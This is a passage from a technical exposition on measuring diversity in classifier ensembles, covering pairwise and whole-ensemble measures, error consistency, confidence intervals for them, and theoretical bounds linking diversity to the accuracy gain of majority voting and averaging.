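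For ensembles of the same size and mean accuracy, disagreement and the five measures in the list therefore produce the same ranking. Kuncheva and Whitaker observed this when they listed all 563 ways to distribute right and wrong answers among three members that are each right on 18 of 30 inputs. Eight of the ten measures ranked the 563 ensembles in the same order or its reverse, and only Q and CFD differed. Correlation was among the eight because it equals kappa when members are equally accurate, and entropy because it is 1.5 times the disagreement when there are three members. Both can give other rankings in ensembles that are larger or have members of unequal accuracy.

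Reporting all ten diversity measures adds little. Mean accuracy, the disagreement and Q of every pair, and CFD give most of the same information, and GD can be calculated from mean accuracy and the average disagreement with one division.

Combining the last two equations gives kappa = 1 − GD/p. Independent members of equal accuracy have a kappa of 0, so their GD equals their accuracy. A GD of 0.8 therefore means more diversity than independence would give if the members are 70% accurate, but considerably less if they are 95% accurate.

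Some measures also depend on the number of members. Kuncheva and Whitaker calculate the difficulty variance for seven members with 60% accuracy. The variance is 0.240 if the members are identical, 0.034 if they are independent and 0.004 in an example where they fail on different inputs. For independent members with this accuracy, the variance is 0.24 divided by the number of members, so three would have 0.08. Difficulty variances are therefore only comparable between ensembles of the same size.

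Measures also differ in whether they distinguish shared success from shared failure. Swapping every 1 and 0 in the example turns the members into classifiers with 40% accuracy. Mean Q stays at −0.158, and correlation, disagreement, entropy, Kohavi-Wolpert variance and kappa don't change either. GD falls from 0.639 to 0.426, CFD falls from 0.717 to 0.6, and double fault rises from 0.144 to 0.344. The difficulty variance doesn't change, because the share of members that are right has the same variance as the share that are wrong, although Kuncheva and Whitaker also class this measure as sensitive to the swap. They show that an insensitive measure can mislead, using an ensemble of two members that are always right and one that is always wrong. Its entropy is 1, the highest possible, and the vote is always right. If a copy of the bad member replaces one of the good ones, the entropy is still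 1, but the vote is always wrong.

### Error consistency, or kappa for a pair

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency, a version of kappa for pairs, to compare image classifiers with people. Calculating it takes three steps.

1. Find the observed agreement c_obs, the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong.
2. Find the agreement expected from independent members with accuracies p₁ and p₂, which is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).
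3. Error consistency is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

In the 30-input example, A and B agree on 22 inputs, so c_obs is 0.733. Both are 60% accurate, so c_exp is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and error consistency is 0.213/0.48 = 0.44. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives an intuitive interpretation for members of equal accuracy. Error consistency would be 0.44 if B copied A's result, right or wrong, on 44% of inputs and was independent of A on the rest.

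This reading fails when accuracies differ. Suppose one member is right on 90% of inputs and another on 60%. They must disagree on at least 30%, so c_obs can't exceed 0.7. With c_exp at 0.58, error consistency is at most 0.12/0.42 = 0.286. It reaches that value only if the weaker member fails on every input where the stronger one fails, and so never corrects the stronger one's errors. Q is 1 for such a pair. Low error consistency between members of unequal accuracy is therefore poor evidence of diversity.

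Published values of pairwise kappa may also come from different formulas. Kuncheva and Whitaker's pairwise formula divides by p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), and *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) repeats it for neural networks. Error consistency divides by p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). For the pair with 90% and 60% accuracy, Kuncheva and Whitaker's formula gives 0.364, error consistency gives 0.286, and the kappa for whole ensembles, applied to just these two members, gives 0.2. All three are equal if the members are equally accurate.

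Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency among sixteen image networks and found it high throughout. The highest value, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect. They concluded that an ensemble of such networks may be less effective than its builders would like.

### Inputs that every member gets right or wrong

Suppose a tester adds to the example 30 inputs that all three members get right. The members still fail together on the same inputs, but most of the measures change.

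| Measure | More diverse when | Original 30 inputs | With 30 easy inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, mean | lower | −0.158 | 0.319 |
| Correlation, mean | lower | −0.065 | 0.201 |
| Disagreement, mean | higher | 0.511 | 0.256 |
| Double fault, mean | lower | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| Entropy | higher | 0.767 | 0.383 |
| Kohavi-Wolpert variance | higher | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Kappa | lower | −0.065 | 0.201 |
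| Difficulty variance | lower | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| GD | higher | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| CFD | higher | 0.717 | 0.717 |

The ensemble is now less diverse according to most of the measures, more diverse according to double fault, and equally diverse according to GD and CFD. Q rises because N₁₁ is larger for every pair. With enough easy inputs, Q approaches 1 for any pair that has at least one double fault. GD and CFD stay the same because they leave out inputs on which no classifier fails.

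Conversely, removing the 30 easy inputs from the full set of 60 makes the test set harder and lowers mean Q from 0.32 to −0.16. This looks like a large increase in diversity, although failures coincide just as before. Shifted data often contain fewer easy inputs, so a lower Q there doesn't show that the members have begun to fail on different inputs. Kuncheva and Whitaker recommend Q because it is easy to calculate and has a simple value for independence. Q is a reasonable choice for comparing ensembles on one test set, but GD and CFD are safer for comparing test sets.

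GD and CFD fall when the table includes more inputs that every member gets wrong. Adding three of these to the original 30 lowers GD from 0.639 to 0.511 and CFD from 0.717 to 0.635, and raises mean Q to 0.06. Such inputs may simply be mislabelled. If every member correctly recognises a cat that the test set labels as a dog, the table records a coincident failure. It is therefore worth manually checking the labels of all inputs that every member gets wrong before calculating anything.

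Inputs that all members get right, or all get wrong, are common in real test sets. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested thirteen networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks differed in, for example, layout, random start and training procedure. All thirteen were right on 48.2% of the 50,000 test photographs and all were wrong on 14.3%. Their average accuracy was 69%, so if they had been independent and every photograph equally difficult, all thirteen would have been right on less than 1%. Among eleven networks chosen to be as different as possible, at least ten were right on 46.0% of the photographs and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the failures that all networks shared.

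Error consistency among the thirteen networks was around 0.7, regardless of how the networks differed. When Meding and colleagues removed the photographs on which the networks were unanimous, it dropped close to zero for many pairs, and they concluded that these photographs had been masking real differences. Part of this drop is automatic, because removing unanimous inputs reduces N₁₁ and N₀₀ for every pair but leaves N₁₀ and N₀₁ unchanged, so Q can't rise. This makes the method unreliable for small ensembles. With three independent members, each 60% accurate, it changes Q from 0 to −0.61. With thirteen independent members the distortion would be slight, since they would rarely be unanimous, so the conclusion probably holds. But a value near zero on the remaining photographs doesn't mean the networks are independent on the full test set, and no vote among them can correct the failures they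 all share.

### When there are too few failures

Accurate members rarely fail together, so their joint failures are hard to measure. Two independent members with 95% accuracy share an average of 0.05² × 1,000 = 2.5 errors per 1,000 inputs. By chance, about 8% of test sets of this size will contain no double faults, and about 11% will contain five or more. If each member fails on 50 inputs, Q is −1 with no double faults and 0.38 with five, so the same independent pair can look perfectly complementary on one test set and clearly dependent on another.

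If just one of the four cells is empty, Q takes an extreme value, which is −1 if the empty cell is N₀₀ or N₁₁ and 1 if it is N₁₀ or N₀₁. Suppose one member fails on 50 of 1,000 inputs and the other on just one. If that one input is among the 50, Q is 1, and if it isn't, Q is −1. Statisticians often add 0.5 to each cell to avoid such extremes, but a single failure is too little evidence for any formula to measure dependence reliably. Here the correction gives 0.97 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, so the pair looks strongly dependent either way, because the added 0.5 is ten times the 0.05 joint failures that independence predicts.

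If one member never fails, Q and correlation are undefined because both formulas become zero divided by zero. Klein and colleagues prove that error consistency is 0 in this case, as long as the other member makes at least one error. If both members are perfect, error consistency is undefined too.

An estimate of diversity should therefore come with an interval. Klein and colleagues obtain one for error consistency by bootstrapping, which works for the other measures as well:

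1. From the N rows of the correctness table, draw N rows at random, putting each back after drawing it. Keep rows whole, so that the results of different members on one input stay together.
2. Calculate the measure from the rows drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the inputs come in groups, such as several X-rays of each patient, resampling should draw whole patients instead of single X-rays, because images of the same patient are not independent. The interval accounts only for chance in which inputs are in the test set. Retraining the members could change the result by more.

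In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true error consistency of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, and wider for classifiers that were almost always right or almost always wrong. Small samples of that kind also gave estimates that were too low on average, because some resamples contained no errors by one of the classifiers, which sets error consistency to 0. When they applied the method to a well-known comparison of 52 image classifiers with people, every classifier's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. People still agreed with one another more than the classifiers agreed with people.

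As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 inputs and keeping accuracy around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Experimenters can lower accuracy by making the images harder to recognise, but someone with 95% accurate members needs more data. Two independent members with 75% accuracy fail together on about 62 of 1,000 inputs, while at 95% accuracy it takes 25,000 inputs to get the same number of joint failures.

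Bootstrapping fails if the test set contains no double faults. No resample can contain one either, so the interval for the double fault rate runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. A binomial limit is better. If 1,000 inputs produce no double faults, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, at 95% confidence. Independence predicts a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 for two members that are each 95% accurate, so this result doesn't show that they fail together less often than independent members would.

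A measured dependence could be due to chance. Klein and colleagues test for this by simulating many pairs of independent classifiers, with accuracies that fit the data, and counting how often a pair's error consistency is at least as far from zero as the measured value. Geirhos and colleagues also used simulation, noting that the interval published with the original kappa in 1960 later proved wrong, although many papers still use it.

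### Same or different wrong answers

In a two-class problem, two members that are wrong on the same input must have given the same answer. With more classes their answers may differ, but a correctness table contains a 0 for each of them either way. Whether they differ doesn't affect the right answer's chances under a rule that requires more than half of the votes, since three wrong members out of five always prevent it from winning. It can matter under plurality voting, where the class with the most votes wins even without a majority. Suppose two of five members correctly classify a photograph as a cat. Cat wins if the other three answer dog, deer and frog, but loses if all three answer dog.

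Whether wrong outputs are identical matters even more where a system compares outputs to detect errors. The Gothenburg railway system would have turned the signals red if two wrong outputs differed, but it would not have detected the error if they were identical.

Software engineers have long counted such cases separately. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes tests that found 61 distinct faults in twenty programs written for the same task. Seven of these faults occurred in similar form in more than one program, and such faults affected up to 14 programs. Two of the seven were hard to find, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. For one of them, the number of programs giving the same wrong answer varied, so knowing which programs share a fault isn't enough to know how many will give the same wrong answer.

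The simplest measure for classifiers is the share of double faults in which the two wrong answers match. If both members picked at random among the nine wrong classes of a ten-class problem, they would match 11% of the time. But some classes are easier to confuse than others, so two members that misclassify a cat are both likely to choose "dog". A match rate above 11% may therefore reflect how similar certain classes are, and doesn't prove that the members learned the same mistake from a shared source.

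A distinct-failure measure extends the idea to the whole ensemble by modifying CFD. On each input, it groups the wrong members by their answer and counts each group as one distinct failure. In an ensemble of L members, a group of n scores (L − n)/(L − 1), and the measure is the average score over all groups on all inputs. For example, if exactly two of three members fail on each of ten inputs, CFD is 0.5, whatever the wrong answers are. If the two wrong answers match on six inputs and differ on four, they form six groups of two members and eight groups of one, so the distinct-failure score is (6 × ½ + 8 × 1)/14 = 0.79. The score would be 0.5 if the wrong answers matched on every input and 1 if they matched on none.

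Calculating this score requires a second table with each member's actual answers, which requires no extra runs if the tester saves the answers when running the members. CFD measures how often another member is right when one fails, while the distinct-failure score measures how far wrong members would support each other in a plurality vote. If every member gave a different wrong answer on every input, the ensemble would have a perfect distinct-failure score and a CFD of 0.

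Error consistency doesn't distinguish matching from differing wrong answers either, since Geirhos and colleagues calculate it only from whether each answer is right or wrong, regardless of the number of classes. Two members that fail on exactly the same inputs have an error consistency of 1 even if they never give the same wrong answer. Klein and colleagues mention a variant, proposed by Shashwat Goel and others in 2025, that compares the actual answers and adjusts the agreement expected by chance for the accuracy of the two classifiers.

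## Predicting the gain from combining

A diversity score helps someone building an ensemble only if ensembles with better scores also gain more from combining. The 30-input example shows that they don't always. Each of its three members is right on 60% of the inputs, and their correctness is slightly negatively correlated. Independent members of this accuracy would reach 64.8% by majority vote, but these three reach only 56.7%.

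Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, explain such cases by splitting disagreement into two parts, for two-class problems with an odd number of members. If the vote is right on an input, any member that dissents is wrong, but its error does no harm. If the vote is wrong, a dissenting member is right, but its correct answer is wasted. Good diversity is the share of all members' answers that are harmless errors, and bad diversity is the share that are wasted correct answers. It follows that

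vote error = mean member error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Three members give 90 answers on 30 inputs, with an average error of 0.400. The vote is right by two to one on ten inputs, so good diversity is 10/90 = 0.111. It is wrong by two to one on thirteen, so bad diversity is 13/90 = 0.144. The vote error is therefore 0.400 − 0.111 + 0.144 = 0.433.

The gain over the mean member is good diversity minus bad diversity, but most diversity measures reflect the sum of the two. For three members, the mean disagreement is exactly twice that sum, so here it is 2 × (0.111 + 0.144) = 0.511. Entropy is proportional to the sum for any odd number of members. High disagreement can therefore accompany a large gain or a large loss.

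### The limits of a majority vote

For given member accuracies, a majority vote is most accurate when the correct answer wins by a single vote on some inputs and every member is wrong on the rest, because no correct answers are then surplus or outvoted. It is least accurate when the correct answer either wins unanimously or loses by a single vote. With three members that are each 60% accurate, as in the ten-input example, the vote is 90% accurate in the best case and 40% in the worst.

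For L members with the same error rate e, the vote error can be as low as e − (1 − e)(L − 1)/(L + 1), or zero if that is negative. It can be as high as 2eL/(L + 1), provided this does not exceed 1. Three members that are each 90% accurate can produce a vote that is 85% to 100% accurate. In a very large ensemble, the vote error can approach twice the error of a member.

Knowing how often each pair of members fails together narrows this range less than one might expect. The two ensembles below each have three members, tested on 30 inputs.

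| Number of members that fail | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, ensemble X | 6 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 80% |
| Inputs, ensemble Y | 12 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 40% |

If the 18 inputs are spread evenly over the members in X and over the pairs in Y, every member of both ensembles is 60% accurate and both members of every pair fail on six inputs. For every pair in both ensembles, Q is 0.33, double fault is 0.2, disagreement is 0.4 and GD is 0.5. No measure calculated from pairs can distinguish X from Y, although one ensemble's vote is twice as accurate as the other's. CFD does distinguish them, since it is 0.75 for X and 0.5 for Y.

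The missing information is how often all three members fail together. For any three members,

vote error = 3 × mean double fault − 2 × share of inputs on which all three fail.

The vote error is therefore between one and three times the mean double fault. The vote is certain to have a lower error than the average member if the mean double fault is less than a third of the mean error, which is equivalent to a GD above 2/3. The 30-input example has a GD of 0.639, just below this threshold.

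### Four experiments on diversity and gain

Kuncheva and Whitaker used rank correlation to test how well their ten measures predict the benefit of combining. Rank correlation is 1 if the ensembles fall in the same order on both quantities, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if there is no relation. The table gives absolute values.

| Ensembles | What the measures had to predict | Rank correlation |
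|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers; members and pairs nearly alike | Gain over the best member | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All 563 possible ensembles of three 60% members on 30 inputs | Vote accuracy | 0.51 for Q, 0.74 for CFD, 0.52 for the other eight |
| 14,700 ensembles for breast cancer data | Gain of majority vote over the best member | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Bagged and random classifiers, two data sets | Ensemble accuracy | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

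In the simulation, a program generated right and wrong answers on 1,000 inputs for ensembles of three, five or nine members. It gave the members of an ensemble nearly equal accuracy, either 60% or 70%, and aimed for the same Q in every pair. Kuncheva and Whitaker then selected ensembles so that all achievable values of mean Q were about equally common. Under these conditions every measure predicted the gain almost perfectly. The ensembles that did worse than their best member all had positively dependent but not identical members, so identical members were not the worst case.

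The enumeration kept the equal accuracies but allowed any pattern of failures, and the correlations fell sharply. Kuncheva and Whitaker attribute this to unequal dependence, because an average over pairs can hide one pair of near-duplicates. Unequal dependence can't be the whole explanation, because ensembles X and Y are both among the 563 and have the same Q for every pair. How often all three members fail together also matters, which probably explains why CFD did better than the pairwise measures. In the simulation, the gain followed Q so closely that ensembles of three with the same Q must have had similar numbers of triple failures.

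They also found that each measure has a threshold beyond which an improvement is guaranteed, even when the pairs differ. For three 60% members, the formula above gives a threshold of 0.133 for double fault, equivalent to a disagreement of 0.533 and a kappa of −0.11. Independent members have a kappa of 0, so they don't reach this threshold, even though they gain from voting. The threshold is therefore too strict to be of much use for members this weak.

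The breast cancer experiment used trained classifiers to tell benign from malignant tissue in 569 samples, each described by ten features, such as measurements of cell nuclei. Kuncheva and Whitaker divided the features among three members in every way that gave them four, four and two features or four, three and three. They trained simple linear or quadratic classifiers on half of the samples and tested them on the other half. CFD had the highest correlation with the gain from a majority vote, at 0.38, and Q had the lowest, at 0.17. The results were similar for seven other ways of combining the outputs, with no correlation above 0.47.

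Two of the correlations had the wrong sign. The gain tended to be larger in ensembles with more double faults or a higher difficulty variance, although both indicate less diversity. This is probably because ensembles with few double faults often have accurate members, which makes the best member hard to beat.

In the last experiment, each ensemble had nine members. Some ensembles used bagging, in which each member trains on a random resample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Others consisted of linear classifiers with random coefficients, accepted if they were more accurate on the training data than always choosing the most common class. The tasks were to distinguish two kinds of speech sound and to separate three artificial clouds of points. Kuncheva and Whitaker repeated each set-up with 500 random splits into training and test data. The correlations were weak on average, but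 a few were strong. The strongest, −0.95, was between double fault and majority-vote accuracy for bagged neural networks on the speech data. The correlation for CFD reached 0.70 with random classifiers on the artificial data.

Kuncheva and Whitaker point to several limits of these results. The improvements on the breast cancer data were small, so there was little for a measure to predict, and those ensembles had only three members. They also note that no natural population of ensembles exists, so a correlation depends on how the experimenter produces the ensembles. Methods that deliberately make members complementary might show a stronger correlation. They conclude that the case for diverse members is sound, but that nobody had yet found a diversity measure that helps build better ensembles.

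This is a fair reading of the data, but it concerns the difficult task of ranking ensembles made by one method for one problem. A measure that fails at this may still distinguish nearly identical members from usefully different ones.

### Predicting accuracy is not predicting gain

The double fault predicted the ensemble's accuracy well but the gain from combining poorly, because it equals the mean error minus half the disagreement. For example, an ensemble of three identical members with 70% accuracy has a double fault of 0.3, and one of three identical members with 90% accuracy has a double fault of 0.1. These values correctly predict that the second ensemble is more accurate, but neither ensemble gains anything from voting.

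Shipp and Kuncheva had found the same effect in an earlier study of ten diversity measures and ten combining rules. Their only positive finding was that double fault and difficulty variance correlated reasonably well with the results of majority voting and one other rule. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly connected to ensemble accuracy.

A test of a diversity measure should therefore hold the members' accuracy constant, for example by comparing only ensembles with similar mean accuracy. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) applies such a control to majority votes among language models. Once mean accuracy is fixed, disagreement and double fault carry the same information, as does a third measure from the paper, the share of inputs on which at least one of a pair fails. If all three predict the gain after a linear adjustment for accuracy, those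 results count as only one piece of evidence. Experiments are still needed to determine whether the information they share predicts the gain reliably.

The same audit includes the Jaccard index, which keeps some information of its own. For a pair, the index is the double fault divided by the share of inputs on which at least one member fails, and it equals one minus the pair's CFD. Its average over several pairs differed by up to 0.089 from the value computed from the averaged counts.

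Durrant and Lim (2020), in *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, are more optimistic than Kuncheva and Whitaker. They stress that earlier work examined diversity measures in isolation, and argue from extensive experiments that common measures help predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

A model of how difficulty varies over the inputs can predict the vote error when a diversity score alone cannot. Suppose three members each have 20% error and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The double fault, the share of inputs on which both members of a pair fail, is then 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.088, so the vote error could be anything from 8.8% to 26.4%. If we also assume that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, all three members fail together on 5.0% of inputs and the vote error is 16.4%. The accuracy of the prediction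 depends on the assumed curve, which we can check against the observed numbers of inputs on which none, one, two or three members fail.

### Exact results for averaging

When an ensemble averages numerical predictions instead of counting votes and is scored by squared error, its gain over the average member exactly equals its diversity, measured as the variance of the members' predictions. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby proved this identity in 1994, and the Brier score result for deep ensembles is an application of it.

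Suppose three members put the probability of pneumonia at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so their average is 0.6.

| | Mean squared error of members | Squared error of average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has pneumonia | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Patient does not | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The gain depends only on how far apart the predictions are, so it is the same for both diagnoses and can be calculated without the correct label.

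With majority voting, however, the same disagreement can produce a gain or a loss. Two of the three members give pneumonia a probability above one half, so the vote is "pneumonia". If the patient has it, the vote is right while a third of the members are wrong, which is a gain. If the patient doesn't, the vote is wrong while a third of the members are right, which is a loss of the same size.

Accuracy depends on zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that, under this loss, the difference between mean member error and ensemble error must depend on the correct labels, whichever combining rule the ensemble uses. Changing the rule in the example to answer "no pneumonia" would only reverse which diagnosis brings the gain. So no measure based on disagreement alone can give the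 exact gain in accuracy. This is also why Brown and Kuncheva had to separate inputs the vote gets right from those it gets wrong.

For many other losses, Wood and colleagues show that an exact, label-free formula exists if the combining rule matches the loss. The matching rule picks the prediction with the smallest average loss relative to the members' predictions. For squared error, this is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, it is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class, rescaled so that the results add up to 1.

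Deep ensembles usually take the ordinary mean of the members' probabilities, even when they are scored by cross-entropy. Suppose two members put the probability of pneumonia at 0.9 and 0.5. The ordinary mean is 0.70, and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.75. Compared with the members' average cross-entropy, the ordinary mean lowers the score by 0.043 nats if the patient has pneumonia and by 0.294 if not. The geometric mean lowers it by 0.112 in both cases.

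| Combining rule | Gain if the patient has pneumonia | Gain if the patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Rescaled geometric mean | 0.11 | 0.11 |

On this score, neither rule can do worse than the members do on average, but only the geometric mean gives a gain that doesn't depend on the diagnosis. This makes the geometric mean easier to analyse but not necessarily better, and Wood and colleagues don't claim that matching the rule to the score makes ensembles more accurate.

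### What diversity can and can't remove

Wood and colleagues also average over repeated training, for instance with different training sets or random starts. For losses with a suitable decomposition, they obtain

expected ensemble loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. Bias is the loss due to error in the centre of a member's predictions over all training runs. Variance is the scatter of the predictions from individual runs around that centre. Diversity is the expected scatter of the members' predictions around the ensemble's prediction.

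Diversity reduces the loss only if bias and variance stay the same, so maximising it is not a sensible goal in itself. Wood and colleagues illustrate this with bagged neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Networks with 20 hidden units formed a more diverse ensemble than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks was better because its members had lower bias and variance. When Wood and colleagues instead increased only the number of trees in an ensemble, average bias and variance stayed constant and the entire improvement came from diversity.

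If all members come from the same training process and the combining rule matches the loss, diversity can't exceed the average variance. Averaging then removes variance but leaves the bias. Suppose repeated training runs give a patient with pneumonia an average predicted probability of 0.3 of having it. As more runs are added to the ensemble, its prediction approaches 0.3 and its squared error approaches 0.49. In the theory of averaging, coincident failure appears as this shared bias. Members of different designs can have different average predictions, and the combined bias can then be lower than the members' average bias.

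For majority voting, Wood and colleagues replace these terms with their effects on the error rate. Their "diversity-effect" is the mean member error minus the ensemble error, which is the same as the gain. The decomposition therefore doesn't predict the gain, but it can help explain measured differences between methods. On the digit data, for example, random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees with extra randomness in how each tree grows, did worse than plain bagging in small ensembles and better in large ones. The extra randomness increased the effect of variance, but a larger diversity-effect made up for this as the ensembles grew.

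An older formula, by Kagan Tumer and Joydeep Ghosh, comes closer to predicting classification error. It concerns the added error, meaning the error above the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. If L members have the same added error and δ is the average correlation between their probability estimates, averaging multiplies the added error by

(1 + δ(L − 1)) / L.

The factor is 0.1 for ten uncorrelated members and 0.55 for ten members with δ = 0.5. If δ stays the same, adding members can't bring the factor below δ. Suppose the best possible classifier is wrong on 8% of inputs and each member is wrong on 10%. Ten members with δ = 0.5 then reduce the added error from 2 percentage points to 1.1, so the ensemble is wrong on 9.1% of inputs.

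The formula depends on strong assumptions. As Kuncheva and Whitaker point out, it treats a member's probabilities for different classes as independent, which is impossible because they must add up to 1. It also assumes that one member's estimate for one class is independent of another member's estimate for a different class. They found no information on how much violating these assumptions matters. Wood and colleagues note that the relation holds near decision boundaries, where two classes are about equally likely. The formula is therefore better for understanding why correlated members bring diminishing returns than for forecasting a particular ensemble's error. Since δ is a correlation between probability estimates, the correlation from a correctness table can't be substituted for it.

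### The disagreement-error ratio

In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) study how much majority voting reduces error relative to the mean member error. If members are wrong on 10% of inputs on average and the vote is wrong on 7%, the relative improvement is 30%. They predict this improvement from the disagreement-error ratio, which is the average rate at which two members give different answers, divided by the mean member error. Two members can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the ratio lies between 0 and 2. In two-class problems, the ratio is twice the GD, apart from a correction for small ensembles.

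The correction is needed because Theisen and colleagues draw the two members with replacement, so the same member can be drawn twice and agree with itself. With three members, this lowers the ratio to two thirds of its value for distinct pairs, from 1.28 to 0.85 in the 30-input example.

Their results require a condition called competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on an input. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to ½, W is at least t but below ½ at least as often as it is between ½ and 1 − t. This means the majority vote must be narrowly right at least as often as it is narrowly wrong, whatever margin counts as narrow.

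Without such a condition, voting can do much worse than the average member. If 49% of the members are always right and 51% are always wrong, the mean error is 51% but the vote is always wrong. The ensemble in the 30-input example isn't competent either, because exactly two of its three members are wrong on thirteen inputs, while exactly one is wrong on only ten.

Theisen and colleagues prove that the vote of a competent ensemble is never less accurate than its members are on average. With three members, assuming competence is close to assuming the conclusion. Competence then means that the vote is right at least half the time and that two-to-one votes are right at least as often as they are wrong. The second requirement is equivalent to good diversity being at least as large as bad diversity. In larger ensembles, competence requires more, because the comparison between right and wrong votes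 must hold at every margin.

Their main theorem limits the relative improvement of a competent ensemble in a problem with K classes:

ratio ≥ relative improvement ≥ (2(K − 1) × ratio − (3K − 4)) / K.

With two classes, the lower limit is the ratio minus 1. With ten classes, it is 1.8 times the ratio minus 2.6, which is positive only if the ratio exceeds 1.44. The upper limit is informative only when the ratio is below 1.

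These limits are wide. If the mean error is 10% and two members disagree on 8% of inputs, the ratio is 0.8, so the relative improvement can be anywhere from 0 to 80% and the vote error anywhere from 2% to 10%. Theisen and colleagues say their theory guarantees low improvement when the ratio is below 1, but at 0.8 it allows a large improvement. The evidence for low improvement in this range comes mainly from their experiments.

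### Members that fit their training data perfectly

In those experiments, Theisen and colleagues varied the size of the members and compared the ratio with the relative improvement. The relationship was almost linear, with an ordinary correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both of which used data on thyroid disease. These correlations are much higher than Kuncheva and Whitaker's, but the test was easier, because changing the size of the members changes their disagreement and error far more than reshuffling features does. The slope also differed between kinds of classifier on the same data, so a line fitted to random forests can't forecast the improvement for neural networks.

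The improvement depended strongly on whether the members interpolate, meaning that they classify every training example correctly:

- **Random-feature classifiers**, which pass inputs through fixed random weights and train only a final layer, had the highest ratio and the largest improvement at the size where they just began to interpolate. Both fell as the classifiers grew further.
- **Deep ensembles** of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 showed a similar change, sometimes a sharp one, as network width and training settings varied. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 had interpolating members.
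- **BERT networks** for text, 25 to an ensemble, had ratios below 1 and small improvements on all seven language tasks tested. They were large relative to the training sets.
- **Bayesian networks**, which are samples from the range of networks that fit the data plausibly, did not interpolate. They had ratios above 1 and large improvements.
- **Random forests** kept their high ratio and improvement beyond the point of interpolation. A tree stops growing once it fits its training data, so allowing it more branches changes nothing.

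Competence held in all of these settings except two of the language tasks, where the violations were small and may have been noise from small test sets.

A builder with large networks that fit their training data perfectly should therefore expect a modest relative improvement, at least over the mean member. Using weaker members just to increase that improvement would be a mistake. Brown and Kuncheva built ensembles of random straight lines, each dividing a checkerboard pattern into two classes. Ensembles drawn from the full pool improved more on their members than those drawn from the most accurate quarter of a larger pool, but the ensembles of accurate lines had lower vote error.

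Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, tighten the limits for interpolating networks with a quantity they call polarization. If W is the share of members that fail on an input, polarization is the share of inputs where W exceeds one half, divided by the average of W². For a large ensemble, that average nearly equals the mean double fault, so the vote error, leaving ties aside, is at most about the polarization times the mean double fault.

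Polarization can't exceed 4 in any ensemble, or 2 in a competent one. Kim and colleagues conjecture that it is below 4/3 for independently trained, interpolating networks. They tested such networks on several data sets, and all but one were below that value. Suppose three networks have a mean error of 5% and a mean double fault of 3%, and a builder is considering training many more in the same way. The vote error of a large ensemble would then be at most 12% with no assumption, 6% if the ensemble is competent and 4% if the conjecture holds. Only the 4% bound is below the networks' mean error, so the bounds guarantee a gain only if the conjecture holds.

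Kim and colleagues also combine polarization with a result on how disagreement changes as an ensemble grows to estimate the vote error of a large ensemble from three members. They report that the estimates were quite accurate for several combinations of network design and data set. Such an estimate is more useful than a diversity score alone for deciding whether to train more members.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

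It is best to rank candidate ensembles by their vote accuracy when possible. Anyone with a correctness table can calculate it, and Kuncheva and Whitaker warn against using diversity as a replacement. A diversity measure becomes useful when there are too many candidates to evaluate this way. Fifty classifiers can form about 2.5 billion ensembles of nine, but only 1,225 pairs. The mean double fault is a reasonable choice for the initial ranking because it reflects accuracy as well as joint failure. That mixture is a drawback in a measure of diversity but helps in ranking ensembles. The builder can then calculate the vote accuracy of the most promising ensembles on labelled inputs not used in the ranking.

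One can explain why a vote did well or badly by counting the inputs on which none, one, two or more members fail, and by calculating good and bad diversity. In the 30-input example, exactly two of the three members failed on each of the thirteen inputs the vote got wrong, so replacing one member could correct any of these errors. If all three had failed on those inputs, replacing one would not have corrected any of the errors. For an ensemble that averages probabilities, the Brier score and the spread of the predictions give an equally exact account.

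The mean double fault bounds the gain of a three-member vote. If the mean member error is 10% and the mean double fault is 2%, the vote error is between 2% and 6%, so the gain over the mean member is between 4 and 8 points. These bounds don't assume competence or equal accuracy. With L members, the upper limit on the vote error is 4L/(L + 1) times the mean double fault. For 25 members with the same rates, this limit is 7.7%, but assuming competence would lower it to 4.6%.

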